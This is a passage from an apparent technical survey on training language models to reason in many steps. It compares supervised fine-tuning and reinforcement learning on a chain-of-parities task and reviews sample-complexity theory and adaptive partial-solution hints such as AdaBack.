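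*KARL* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a search agent, whose best of two attempts scored higher than its base model's best of 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could not find the same solutions.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes a model whose RL version scored 36 points higher than the original at 192 attempts when only answers with correct reasoning counted. However, the original model ran without extended thinking, which lowered its score. The paper explains the conflicting findings of earlier studies by such differences in answer format and token limits. Yang's results are consistent with this, since a base model that runs out of tokens can appear unable to solve a problem.

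Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used SFT to bring unsolved problems within RL's reach. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of its ability. Then they chose ten problems just inside that edge and ten just outside, ran SFT on a teacher model's solutions to them, and continued with RL. After three such rounds, pass@256 on mathematics benchmarks averaged 9.8 points above the base models across five models, whereas RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

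We would expect this result if RL lacked only a starting point on the hardest problems. The teacher's solutions may also have taught more general habits, because the teacher was instructed to check its work and use several approaches to each problem. Either way, so few demonstrations could help only because the models were already competent at mathematics and could apply what they learned to other problems.

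## How dependence between reasoning steps helps and harms learning

Amani and colleagues liken the chain-of-parities to ordinary reasoning, where early mistakes cascade through the solution. But later steps would be far harder without the earlier ones, which have already computed part of the result. What the model sees in training and how the checker scores its output determine whether this dependence helps or harms learning.

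### What written steps save

Suppose the answer is the parity of 16 of the 32 input bits, and the learner isn't told which 16. There are 601 million possible sets, and only the parity of the right one correlates with the answer. A demonstration could write out a running parity in 15 steps, starting with the XOR of the first two relevant bits and then XORing each result with the next relevant bit. Each step is the parity of just two visible bits. Even at the last step, when the 32 inputs and 14 earlier results are visible, there are only 1,035 pairs to choose from.

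Seeing the steps mostly saves computation. A learner with unlimited computing could identify the right set from about 30 answers without seeing any steps, but gradient training has limited computing. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, study parities in which the relevant bits are a fixed share of the input. A number of examples that grows as a power of the input length is enough for a gradient method when the steps are written out as a tree of two-bit parities, but without the steps the method can stay close to chance with that many examples.

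Once the model has learned from the steps, it no longer needs them. In the training scheme of Huang and colleagues, the first stage shows the whole tree, and each later stage blanks out one more level, which the transformer learns to compute in a hidden layer. After four stages, the model can give the parity of 16 bits without writing out the steps. The network could therefore always represent the solution and needed the steps only to learn it. The proof uses a simplified transformer with a custom attention mask and weights rounded after every update.

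Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, reach a similar contrast by a different route. Their upper bound on the error for parity grows linearly with the number of bits if the model writes a chain of thought, and exponentially if it doesn't. The bound assumes that training finds a solution at least as small and as flat as one they construct by hand. (A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss.)

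### One rule applied at every step

How many demonstrations does a learner need as chains get longer? Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, set up a framework for this question. An unknown rule $f$ reads a string of tokens and returns the next one. Starting from a prompt $x$, the same rule produces every token of a chain of length $T$:

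$$y_t = f(x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}), \qquad t = 1, \ldots, T$$

The last token $y_T$ is the answer. The learner has a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate rules, one of which is correct. In one version of the problem, the training examples show all $T$ tokens, as demonstrations do, and in the other they show only the prompt and the answer.

If the class is a finite list, the length of the chain does not matter in either version. Each rule gives one answer per prompt however many steps it takes, so a longer chain adds no new candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any rule that fits

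$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples gets at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new prompts wrong. For a list of 16,215 rules, the number of triples at the last step of the chain-of-parities, and with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, this is about 510 examples. It is the same for chains of 16 tokens and of 16,000.

Many classes are infinite, for instance because their rules have real-valued weights. The usual measure of their size is the VC dimension $D$, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. The class of all parities over 47 bits has $D = 47$. Learning a single-step rule takes on the order of $D/\varepsilon$ examples.

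For longer chains, Joshi and colleagues prove that about $D \log T$ examples are enough if the steps are visible, while hidden steps can require about $D \times T$. A counting argument explains the gap. A set of $m$ demonstrations contains $mT$ known strings, each with its correct next token. The class can behave in at most about $(emT/D)^D$ different ways on these strings, and the logarithm of this number grows as $D \log T$. If the steps are hidden, the learner does not know which strings the rule produced along the way, so the count has to cover up to $2^T$ possible continuations of each prompt. Replacing $T$ with $2^T$ in the count changes $\log T$ to $T$ in the result.

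Work in 2026 settled most of what was left open:

- Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the $\log T$ for visible steps, at the price of a factor that can be exponential in $D$. For hidden steps, they proved that almost any growth between constant and linear can occur, such as $\log T$ or $\sqrt{T}$, depending on the class.
- Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removed the extra factor as well. Learning to reproduce the entire chain takes no more examples, up to a constant, than learning to predict one token. But the learner in the proof has to build an enormous graph for every new prompt.
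- Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same bound for binary tokens with a practical recipe. It draws random samples from the demonstrations, fits one predictor to each sample, and lets the predictors vote on every token.

A single predictor has to be right at every step, and for some classes this requirement brings back the $\log T$. Voting helps because it requires only that most predictors are right at each step, so different predictors can fail at different steps. The number of predictors needed grows very slowly with chain length. At $\delta = 0.05$, the method of Altabaa and colleagues uses 10 predictors for a chain of 16 tokens and 26 for a chain of a million.

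| What produces the steps | Examples needed, steps visible | Examples needed, steps hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One rule from a finite list | independent of $T$ | independent of $T$ |
| One rule from a class of finite VC dimension | independent of $T$ | from constant to linear in $T$ |
| A different rule at every step | up to linear in $T$ | up to linear in $T$, apart from logarithms |

If the training demonstrations show the steps and all the steps follow one rule, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the chain, even though one wrong token makes the whole output count as wrong. Each step in a 100-step chain needs an error rate about 100 times lower than a one-step task would require, but each demonstration also contains 100 examples of the rule.

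A language model applies the same weights at every position, so formally it always uses one rule. This helps only if the rule is simple, because a rule that does something unrelated at each position belongs to a class whose VC dimension grows with $T$. Amani and colleagues' simplification, which treats every parity as a separate problem, corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

Visible steps can also make an intractable learning problem computationally easy. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a rule that takes a weighted vote over the last $d$ bits and appends the result. About $d^2$ examples contain enough information to learn this rule, whether or not the steps are visible. If they are visible, finding the weights is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. No efficient algorithm can do better than a weak guess when the steps are hidden, assuming that certain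 small circuits are hard to learn, which would follow from the security of standard encryption methods.

### Every step right at once

Dependence can still do harm, in four separate ways. The most obvious is that all the steps have to be right in the same attempt. The formula $p^n$ assumes equally reliable steps, but a more general version holds for any kind of dependence:

$$q = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

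Here $p_i$ is the chance of getting step $i$ right, given that all earlier steps are right. What happens after the first mistake doesn't affect the formula, because the attempt has already failed if the checker requires every step to be right.

The chain-of-parities has this all-or-nothing feature, but its errors do not make later steps harder. For the input 101 and the $Y$ bits 011, the correct $Z$ bits are 1, 0, 0. If the model writes 0 for the first $Z$ bit and follows the rule from there, it will get 0, 1, 1, with every bit wrong. Yet each bit after the first is still the XOR of three bits the model can see, so it is no harder to compute than before.

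A second mistake can hide the first. If the model also gets step 2 wrong, it writes 0, 0, 0, and the last bit is correct again, so a checker that tested only that bit would accept the output. Something similar happens in real reasoning. Amani and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Uesato and colleagues on school mathematics, in which rewarding only final answers gave similar accuracy to rewarding each step but left far more errors in the reasoning.

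The all-or-nothing requirement weighs on RL much more than on SFT, which gives credit for each step separately.

### Mistakes the demonstrations never contain

SFT trains the model on each step given the correct earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing. When the model generates its own output, it has to continue from what it wrote, including its mistakes. In the ledger example, it might mistakenly write a negative balance. If no demonstration had a negative balance, the model would then have to apply the hidden charging rule to a case it has never seen. Teacher forcing can also reward a shortcut that works only while the earlier steps are correct, as happens in some graph-search tasks.

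This kind of harm matters when the attempt can still succeed, for example when the checker looks only at the final answer or when an agent can undo its last action. It is also the most likely explanation for Sinha and colleagues' finding that models without a chain of thought made more errors once their earlier errors were in the context.

In the chain-of-parities, the mismatch between the demonstrations and the model's own outputs does not affect the score. After the first step, all eight combinations of $Z_{i-1}$, $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are equally common in the demonstrations, so a model that has learned the three-bit rule has been trained on every case. A model might instead have learned to XOR all the $X$ and $Y$ bits so far. Both formulas fit every demonstration and differ only after a mistake, when the output has already failed.

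### Feedback on the model's own steps

A natural remedy is to train the model on its own outputs. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, prove that the result depends on how the trainer marks those outputs. They consider functions of $k$ bits that break down into a chain or tree of identical two-bit functions. Parity is one case, and "all of these bits are 1" and "at least one of these bits is 1" are two others. For parity, the four ways of training compare as follows:

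| Training | Earlier steps in view | Feedback on each step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with teacher forcing | correct ones | the correct token | learns all steps together |
| SFT without teacher forcing | the model's own | the token from the correct chain | learns one step per update |
| RL with a process reward | the model's own | whether the step follows from the model's previous step | learns all steps together |
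| RL with a reward for the final answer | the model's own | none before the end | almost no signal |

The slow second row shows what goes wrong when the feedback does not match the context. It does not show a weakness of ordinary SFT for language models, which normally uses teacher forcing. On the chain-of-parities, suppose a model guesses $Z_4$ and then has to match the $Z_5$ in a demonstration with the same $Y$ bits. Its $Z_4$ is wrong half the time, so the target has no correlation with the three bits the model should be combining. The model can learn step 5 only after it gets steps 1 to 4 right. A process reward avoids this by checking whether the new bit follows from the bits actually in the context. Lyu and colleagues confirm that RL with a process reward also slows down to learning one step at a time if the reward is based on the fixed correct chain instead.

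The transformer in these proofs has a single layer and only has to learn which two positions to attend to. For parity, the two-bit operation is built into the layer, which averages the two bits, written as $+1$ and $-1$, and squares the result. This gives 1 if the bits are equal and 0 if they differ. With 32 input bits, each bit starts with 1/32 of the attention, or about 0.03. By the paper's formula, one update with a learning rate of 3 raises this to 0.48 for each of the two relevant bits.

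This is much easier than what Llama had to learn on the chain-of-parities. Lyu and colleagues also restrict attention to the relevant level of the tree and use exact average gradients, which is equivalent to having unlimited examples. Their theorems compare the order in which the methods learn the steps, but do not estimate how many demonstrations or rollouts each method would need.

Their result on final-answer rewards concerns a different failure from the one in the parity experiment by Amani and colleagues. A guess at a single final bit is right half the time, so rewards are common, but the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is correct. Its variance across the possible parities of $d$ bits is at most a constant divided by $2^d$, and $2^{32}$ is about 4.3 billion. With a reward for the whole chain, successes are rare, but each one confirms 16 separate bits.

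The bound on the gradient applies to a model that has no information about which parity is correct. The transformers that Tsilivis and colleagues studied could learn from final answers alone because they had already learned the steps from demonstrations.

Process rewards also have a limitation when no program can grade the steps and a neural network has to learn to do it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a task where the last bit of each block is the parity of the bits before it. Just before that last bit, the earlier bits have already determined the outcome, but it is not yet visible. To grade the output at that point, the network has to learn the parity, so the difficulty moves from the model to the grader.

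### Steps whose inputs are unmarked

A demonstration can show the result of a step without showing which inputs produced it. The chain-of-parities does this at every step. The model is given $Z_{16}$ and 47 earlier bits, with no indication that only three of those 47 matter. If each demonstration copied out $Z_{15}$, $X_{16}$ and $Y_{16}$ just before $Z_{16}$, the model would only have to learn a table with eight rows.

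Leaving steps out of the demonstrations makes the search much harder. If they showed only every second $Z$ bit, each visible $Z$ would be the parity of five bits instead of three: the previous visible $Z$, two $X$ bits and two $Y$ bits. At the last step, 39 bits would be visible, with 575,757 possible sets of five. The rough estimate of $d^{k-1}$ examples for gradient training would rise from about 2,200 to $39^4$, or about 2.3 million.

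This harm affects SFT, and it is the main one that the chain-of-parities adds to the all-or-nothing requirement. It also explains how a task can have a visible chain of thought and still be hard to learn from demonstrations. The theorems on visible steps guarantee that the examples contain enough information about the rule, but they don't establish how hard it is to find a rule that fits. When the rule is a parity of several unmarked bits, gradient training finds it slowly.

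### Correct demonstrations that disagree

The bounds on chain length assume that each prompt has a single correct chain, but most problems have more than one correct solution. Hanneke and colleagues note that a task like theorem proving, where several proofs can be valid, would need a different measure of error.

Training sets often combine several styles of solution. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) mention MathInstruct, whose 13 subsets include both written explanations and programs. They ask whether a learner can still learn when its examples come from several sources that reach the same answers by different steps. Each source follows a weighted-vote rule like the one described above, which is easy to learn from that source alone.

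Two sources are enough to make the problem intractable. Suppose each source supplies the demonstrations for some of the prompts, and every demonstration is labelled by source. The learner can fit a separate predictor to each source, but each predictor is reliable only on its own source's kind of prompt, so the learner also has to determine which one to use on a new prompt. Joshi, Magen and colleagues prove that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do appreciably better than guessing the answer in the worst case.

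The same learner can easily achieve a high pass@2 by writing one solution with each predictor, because one of the two is almost always a correct chain. A checker, if available when the model is used, can pick out the correct one. A model can therefore have a high pass@k even when no efficient training on the same data, including RL, would give it a high pass@1.

Randomly mixing unlabelled demonstrations from different sources can also prevent learning. If the number of sources grows slowly with the size of the problem, even a very large mixed set can be useless to an efficient learner, while a small set from any one source would be enough. Checking the answers would not help, because all of the demonstrations are correct, so the learner would have to filter them by style.

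A learner that can choose its demonstrations can avoid this problem. Joshi, Magen and colleagues describe an algorithm that starts with a large set of prompts and final answers, and requests worked steps for small batches of them. The steps in each batch come from one source, which may differ between batches. The algorithm fits a predictor to each batch and combines the predictors by boosting, which concentrates each new round on the examples that earlier predictors got wrong. A lower target error requires more final answers and slightly more batches, but not larger batches.

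The chain-of-parities has 65,536 valid outputs for every input, so demonstrations for the same input often differ. These differences are harmless because each output includes its free choices as $Y$ bits, and the same rule then determines every $Z$. We can treat the $Y$ bits as part of the prompt, which leaves one correct chain, so the theorems on visible steps apply. The variety helps RL because any valid output earns the reward.

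### Why the two accounts do not conflict

The theory of visible steps suggests that long chains need no more demonstrations than short ones, while the calculation for RL gives a number of attempts that doubles with every step. Both are right, because the total number of attempts is $m \times p^{-n}$ and the theory bounds only $m$, the number of examples an ideal learner needs. The doubling comes from $p^{-n}$, the number of attempts a guessing model makes to find each example.

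In the chain-of-parities task, the number of demonstrations an ideal learner needs grows far more slowly with length than the number of attempts needed to guess correctly by chance. Suppose the learner tries every triple of visible bits and treats each step as a separate problem. At length 16, there are at most 15 × 16,215 candidates across all the degree-3 steps. Each demonstration eliminates any given wrong candidate with probability one half, so about 25 demonstrations leave less than a 1% chance that any wrong one survives. At length 32, the last step has 95 visible bits and 138,415 triples, and the learner needs about 29 demonstrations, four more than at length 16. Over the same range, the average number of attempts before a correct guess rises from 65,536 to 4.3 billion.

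At length 16, finding 25 correct outputs by guessing takes about 1.6 million rollouts, which is probably fewer than the failing run used. An ideal learner could therefore have learned the task from those successes, without any demonstrations. RL failed at this length both because successes were rare and because gradient training needs far more of them than an ideal learner does. At length 32, rarity would be enough to make RL fail, because even an ideal learner would need about 125 billion rollouts to get its 29 successes.

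## Training on partly revealed solutions as a test of the explanation

If SFT followed by RL fails on the chain-of-parities because correct outputs are too rare, making correct outputs common should let the same model learn from the same demonstrations and checker. Amani and colleagues tested this with their method, adaptive backtracking (AdaBack), in which the model sees the beginning of a demonstration during RL and writes only the rest.

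### Adjusting the hint to each problem

In the simplest version, the trainer reveals every step except the last. If the model gets a step right with probability $p$, it earns a reward once in $1/p$ attempts instead of once in $p^{-n}$. Once the model has learned the last step, the trainer hides the last two, and so on back to the beginning.

This works only if the model rarely fails on the steps it has already learned. If it guesses the first step of a 100-step task and gets each of the other 99 right 95% of the time, it succeeds about once in 320 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about once in five.

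Real solutions have no clearly marked steps and vary in difficulty, so AdaBack chooses the length of the hint separately for each problem. It stores a lower limit $\rho_{\min}$ and an upper limit $\rho_{\max}$ for the share of the solution to reveal, usually starting at 0 and 1. Each time the problem comes up, training proceeds as follows:

1. The trainer draws a share $\rho$ at random between the two limits and shows the model that share of the demonstration.
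2. The model writes eight continuations, and the checker scores each completed output.
3. If the average reward is below 0.5, $\rho_{\min}$ rises to $\rho$, so the next hint will be longer.
4. If the average reward is 0.5 or more, $\rho_{\max}$ falls to $\rho$ and $\rho_{\min}$ returns to 0, so the next hint will be shorter.

For example, if the model fails when given 60% of the solution, the next hint covers between 60% and 100%. If it then succeeds with 90%, the next hint covers between 0% and 90%. The procedure is a randomised binary search for the shortest hint that lets the model succeed about half the time.

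In one attempt out of ten, the trainer gives no hint. Amani and colleagues found that without these attempts, training was slower and the model had too little practice at solving problems without hints, as it would have to in testing. Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 gave nearly the same final results on school mathematics problems. The researchers chose 0.5 because a reward of either 0 or 1 varies most when half the attempts succeed.

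Under these rules, $\rho_{\max}$ never rises, so a lucky group can shorten the hints too early. On the chain-of-parities, where correct format earns a reward of 0.1, a group needs four successes in eight attempts to average 0.5. A model that guesses reaches that average 64% of the time with one step left, 11% with two and 1% with three. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to shorten a problem's hints far beyond what the model can solve. Even with two steps left, 90% of the groups contain a success to learn from.

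### The last step of the chain

Take the earlier example with input 101 and suppose the trainer reveals the first two steps, 0 1 1 0. The model has to write $Y_3$ and $Z_3$. The previous balance $Z_2$ is 0 and the input bit $X_3$ is 1, so the checker accepts 0 1 and 1 0 and rejects 0 0 and 1 1. A guess succeeds half the time. At any length, the rule for the last step is equivalent to

$$Y_L \oplus Z_L = Z_{L-1} \oplus X_L$$

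Flipping both bits on the left leaves their XOR unchanged, so whenever the checker accepts a continuation, it also accepts its complement.

Amani and colleagues argue that this pair of answers makes learning easier. The two answers are identical before the last step, yet $Z_L$ changes when $Y_L$ does, so $Y_L$ must be one of the bits that determine $Z_L$. That leaves two relevant bits to find, a parity of degree 2. At length 16, the number of candidates drops from 16,215 triples to 1,035 pairs. Gradient training is estimated to need roughly $d^{k-1}$ examples, which falls from about 2,200 to 46.

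The checker makes this possible by scoring both continuations of the same partial solution, which in effect lets the learner change a single bit and see whether the label changes. A demonstration shows only one value of $Y_L$ and the $Z_L$ that goes with it. Two of the 1,024 demonstrations could provide the same comparison only if they agreed on all 16 input bits and the first 15 $Y$ bits, which almost never happens.

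A gradient learner cannot use the demonstrations as efficiently as an ideal learner, so the checker's answers give it what amounts to new training data. Each partial solution has two correct continuations when one step is hidden and 32 when five are hidden, so the 1,024 demonstrations have 2,048 and 32,768 correct continuations in total, respectively. AdaBack's success is therefore due to the demonstrations and the checker together.

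The argument is informal, and Amani and colleagues say they do not explore the exact training dynamics, but one part can be made precise. For a model that guesses, the average RL update on the last step points in the same direction as SFT on the two correct continuations. Any rule that ignores $Y_L$ predicts the same $Z_L$ for both continuations, so it is right about exactly one of them. Such rules make up 15,180 of the 16,215 candidates, and pairing the continuations cancels these rules' chance correlations with the data. The theory does not establish whether a transformer then finds the right rule as easily as an ordinary parity of degree 2, which depends on the network.

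### Results on the chain-of-parities

With AdaBack, Llama 3.2 1B learned the 16-step task in under 700 updates, and the share of the solution revealed shrank as the reward rose. Training took at most 1.4 million rollouts. Guessing whole sequences that many times would have produced only about 22 successes.

Amani and colleagues also tried R3, an older method that uses partial solutions without adapting them. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. R3 cuts each demonstration at several points and trains on all the resulting hints in a random mixture. After more than 16,000 updates on the chain-of-parities, it reached a test reward of only 0.8, which corresponds to about 78% fully correct outputs.

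R3 did provide rewards. If its cuts are equally likely to fall before each of the 16 steps, about a fifth of a guessing model's groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. But most early attempts start too far from the end to succeed, and in many later ones the model practises steps it already knows. Partial solutions were evidently enough for learning to start, and adapting their length made learning more than 20 times faster.

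### Which cause the result supports

SFT followed by RL and SFT followed by AdaBack used the same demonstrations, checker and RL algorithm, but differed in where the model started writing. This is strong evidence that ordinary RL after SFT failed because successes were rare.

The result is much weaker evidence about why SFT fails, because AdaBack changes more than the chance of a reward. It adds correct examples and comparisons between them, as described above. It also lets the model choose its own $Y$ bits, so after any partial solution the model can take the shortcut of copying each $X_i$ into $Y_i$ and repeating the previous $Z$ bit.

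RL could find this shortcut from a small initial habit. Suppose the model repeats the previous $Z$ bit 60% of the time. Copying $X_i$ into $Y_i$ then succeeds 60% of the time, and writing the opposite bit succeeds 40% of the time. The reward favours copying, and the more the model copies, the more it pays to repeat $Z$. Neither habit requires finding a hidden combination of bits. SFT offers no such route, because the $Y$ bits in the demonstrations are random. (If a hint ended between a $Y$ bit and its $Z$ bit, the model would still need the three-bit rule for that one bit.)

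AdaBack's success is therefore compatible with the sample-complexity explanation of SFT's failure but does not confirm it. One further test would be to have the trained model continue sequences with randomly chosen $Y$ bits, which would show whether it learned the rule or the shortcut. Another would be to run SFT on the original demonstrations plus an equal number with the last two bits flipped, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra examples alone. If SFT then learned the last step, exploration would matter mainly as a way to collect those examples.

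### Results on mathematics problems

Amani and colleagues also tested AdaBack on GSM8K and on two harder versions of it. Base-7 GSM8K writes every number in base 7, a format the models had probably rarely seen in pretraining. Tensor-2 GSM8K joins two problems and their solutions into one. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Training | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | Base-7, 1B | Base-7, 3B | Tensor-2, 1B | Tensor-2, 3B |
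|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 7.9 | 63.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 36.7 | 72.7 | 14.4 | 45.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 |
| AdaBack | 39.2 | 73.3 | 18.4 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 49.2 |
| SFT, then AdaBack | 43.2 | 70.7 | 24.5 | 49.9 | 11.3 | 42.2 |

AdaBack without prior SFT did better than SFT followed by RL in five of the six comparisons, though often by only a few points. These differences were much less clear-cut than those on the chain-of-parities task. RL alone failed completely on Tensor-2, but SFT improved the larger model enough for RL to reach 42.7%. On two harder sets of competition-style problems, MATH and DeepScaleR, replacing RL with AdaBack after SFT added between 2.1 and 3.4 points.

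The benefit disappeared when the problems were easy for the model. Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct on MATH and Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K nearly reached their maximum reward early in training, with or without AdaBack. This fits the explanation, because hints can't help exploration much when ordinary attempts already succeed. Amani and colleagues suspect that much of the material was in these models' pretraining data.

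AdaBack, which adapts the hints, did not always beat R3, which mixes them. R3 was slightly ahead on GSM8K, by 41.5% to 39.2% for the smaller model and 74.2% to 73.3% for the larger. The larger model's scores on MATH were practically equal, and AdaBack led in the other three comparisons on MATH and DeepScaleR. GSM8K solutions put each step on its own line, so R3 can cut them cleanly between steps. They are also short, so a gradual curriculum has less room to help.

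Some evidence suggests that AdaBack extends the range of problems a model can solve. On GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model trained with AdaBack had a pass@k well above that of the same model trained with ordinary RL, even for large $k$. Unlike ordinary RL, AdaBack gives the model correct text that it might never have written itself. But Havrilla and colleagues tried a similar form of backtracking on reasoning problems in 2024 and found negligible gains, so partial solutions do not reliably have this effect.

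### From finishing a solution to starting one

A model can become good at finishing solutions without learning to start them. Xi and colleagues first tried moving the starting point back in five or six fixed stages. Performance dropped sharply each time the stage changed, and the final result was only slightly better than ordinary RL. They suggest that the model overfitted to simple patterns in the early stages. Mixing all the stages, as in R3, improved on ordinary RL by an average of 4.1 points across eight reasoning tasks with Llama 2 7B.

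Later methods keep some exposure to the full problem throughout training. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule that gives hints only when all rollouts in a test group receive the same reward. In *MOER* (2026), the hints shrink on a schedule. The model stayed more accurate with a hint than without one, but the gap narrowed steadily during training. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reports that when training also included partial solutions to other prompts, far fewer groups of rollouts on problems without hints had no successes.

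How well the skill carries over depends on how much the model relies on the hint. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound on the success rate $p$ without the hint:

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}$$

Here $p_h$ is the success rate with the hint. The reliance $\rho_c$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the hint makes a correct output, averaged over the model's correct outputs. If $p_h$ is 50% and $\rho_c$ is 2, the model must succeed at least 6.8% of the time without the hint. If $\rho_c$ is 14, the guaranteed success rate is less than one in a million. A hint that makes correct outputs much more likely can therefore produce many rewards even if the model almost never solves the full problem without it.

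### Reverse curricula in earlier reinforcement learning

Working backwards from a solution is older than RL for language models. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* applied the idea to a video game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. The agent started just in front of the first key, where a single jump was enough to reach it. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game, the starting point moved further back. The trained agent scored 74,500, while its only demonstration scored 71,500. Adjusting the starting point to the agent's performance was crucial, and a schedule fixed in advance did not work as well.

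The method works only if the game can be restarted from any point in the demonstration. With a language model, the trainer only has to put the partial solution into the context. Generalisation was a problem even in the game. When the researchers made the agent repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. The approach also worked much less well on two other games.

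Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018), in *Backplay*, independently developed a similar method and analysed an agent looking for a target in a network. They proved that starting near the target can make the training needed grow as a power of the distance to the target instead of exponentially. The proof assumes that only this distance matters and that a simplified random process describes the agent's movements well. Here, drawing starting points uniformly from the whole demonstration takes more training than moving backwards in order, by a factor equal to the distance. R3's slowness on the 16-step chain fits this pattern, although the learners are too different for the theorem to apply directly.

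They also give a case where one demonstration does not help. If the agent starts at a random leaf of a branching tree and has to reach the root, a single path from one leaf leaves out most of the tree. The chain-of-parities task has a new input each time, so it too needs demonstrations for many inputs, or a rule that carries over between inputs.

### Proofs of an exponential saving

For language models, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, represent a problem as a tree with $B$ choices at each of $H$ steps. They prove that for any RL algorithm without hints, there is a problem on which it must try at least

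$$\frac{B^H}{4K}$$

complete paths to reach a 50% success rate, where $K$ is the number of correct paths. For one input of the chain-of-parities, $B$ is 2, $H$ is 32 and $K$ is 65,536, so the formula gives 16,384. With hints taken from a known correct path, they give an algorithm that needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{B H^5 (\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

paths, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the reward for a correct path and the next best reward. The difference shows only on long tasks. With two choices per step, one correct path, a gap of 0.9 and a model that starts by guessing, the explicit version of the upper bound falls below the lower bound only at about 50 steps.

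The theorem covers one problem at a time and assumes the model has separate parameters for every point in the tree, so nothing it learns carries over to another problem. The hint comes from the correct path for that problem, and SFT on the same path would also solve it quickly, by memorising the answer. The theorem therefore shows that partial solutions remove the difficulty of exploration, but not that they help when SFT has too few demonstrations to learn a general rule.

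Liu and colleagues combine hints that shrink over time with SFT on the revealed part. They report that hints alone did worse than SFT followed by RL in one comparison, and attribute this to how little a model learns from a single right-or-wrong verdict. The combination raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B to 9.5%, from 7.3% for SFT followed by RL and 7.4% for R3. With Qwen2.5-3B, which was good enough to explore unaided, ordinary RL did best, at 32.2% against 30.9% for the combination. Llama 3.2 3B badly needed easier exploration, but the combination still scored only 3.7% with it, compared with 4.8% for SFT followed by RL.

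The task that Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) study in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* is closer to the parity problem, because the model has to learn one rule for all inputs. The answer is the parity of $k$ secret bits among $d$, and the model picks the bits one at a time while keeping a running parity. A checker tests only the result, so a wrong choice is still rewarded half the time.

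Without hints, picking the right first bit barely raises the chance of a reward, because the model will probably get a later bit wrong. The advantage is of order $d^{-(k+1)}$, and detecting it takes about the inverse of its square, or $d^{2k+2}$ samples. When a hint leaves only one choice open, the advantage is of order $1/d$, and detecting it takes about $d^2$ samples. Repeating this for every stage takes about $(k+1)d^2$ samples in total. In a simulation with three secret bits among eight, training with shrinking hints succeeded after 76 samples, and training without hints succeeded after 1,600,076. Gradually lengthening the task worked as well as shortening the hints.

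This proof also leaves out part of the difficulty. The model can already XOR two bits and only has to learn which bits to pick, starting with equal probability on every permitted choice. The training scheme needs a checker for each stage, and the lower bound applies only to plain gradient training with a single update. Bu and colleagues also state the general condition for such a saving, which is that the stages together must take less training than learning the full task directly. A curriculum with one very hard stage would therefore save little.

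Training data can provide such stages without hints if it includes problems of many lengths. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that a transformer trained with outcome rewards progresses smoothly from shorter to longer problems when the lengths are close together. Large gaps between lengths lead to long plateaus. All the chains in the parity experiment had 16 steps, so the only easier tasks were those AdaBack made by revealing part of the solution.

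### The need for full demonstrations and a checker

An obvious objection to AdaBack is that it needs both a checker, which SFT does not need, and demonstrations, which RL does not need. The demonstrations must also be complete, even though the model sees only part of each one at a time, because a solution that breaks off halfway cannot provide the easy starting points near the end. The fair comparison is therefore with SFT followed by RL, which uses the same resources, and AdaBack clearly outperforms it on the chain-of-parities.

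The shortage of demonstrations on that task is also artificial. A program that checks every $Z$ bit has to contain the rule, so whoever wrote it could generate as many demonstrations as they liked. The practical case for AdaBack depends on tasks where checking is much easier than solving, such as theorem proving, where a proof checker can confirm every line of a proof without being able to find the proof itself.

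Resnick and colleagues describe a 2017 RL method that needs no demonstrations. It finds suitable starting points by taking random steps backwards from the goal. This works only if the agent's actions are reversible, and a random step backwards from the answer to a mathematics problem would rarely lead to a useful line of reasoning.

Another option is to sample a model many times and take hints from its correct solutions. *Reuse your FLOPs* reports that solutions found this way by a Qwen model were effective hints for a Llama model. But sampling can replace the demonstrations only when some model can already solve the task occasionally.

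## Graph search, chain tracing and puzzle programs

The chain-of-parities experiment tested one small model on one task. Researchers have built other tasks in which many simple steps lead to an output that a program can check. Most studies of these tasks test either training on demonstrations or RL, but not both, so a failure is usually evidence about only one method.

### The shortcut in star graphs

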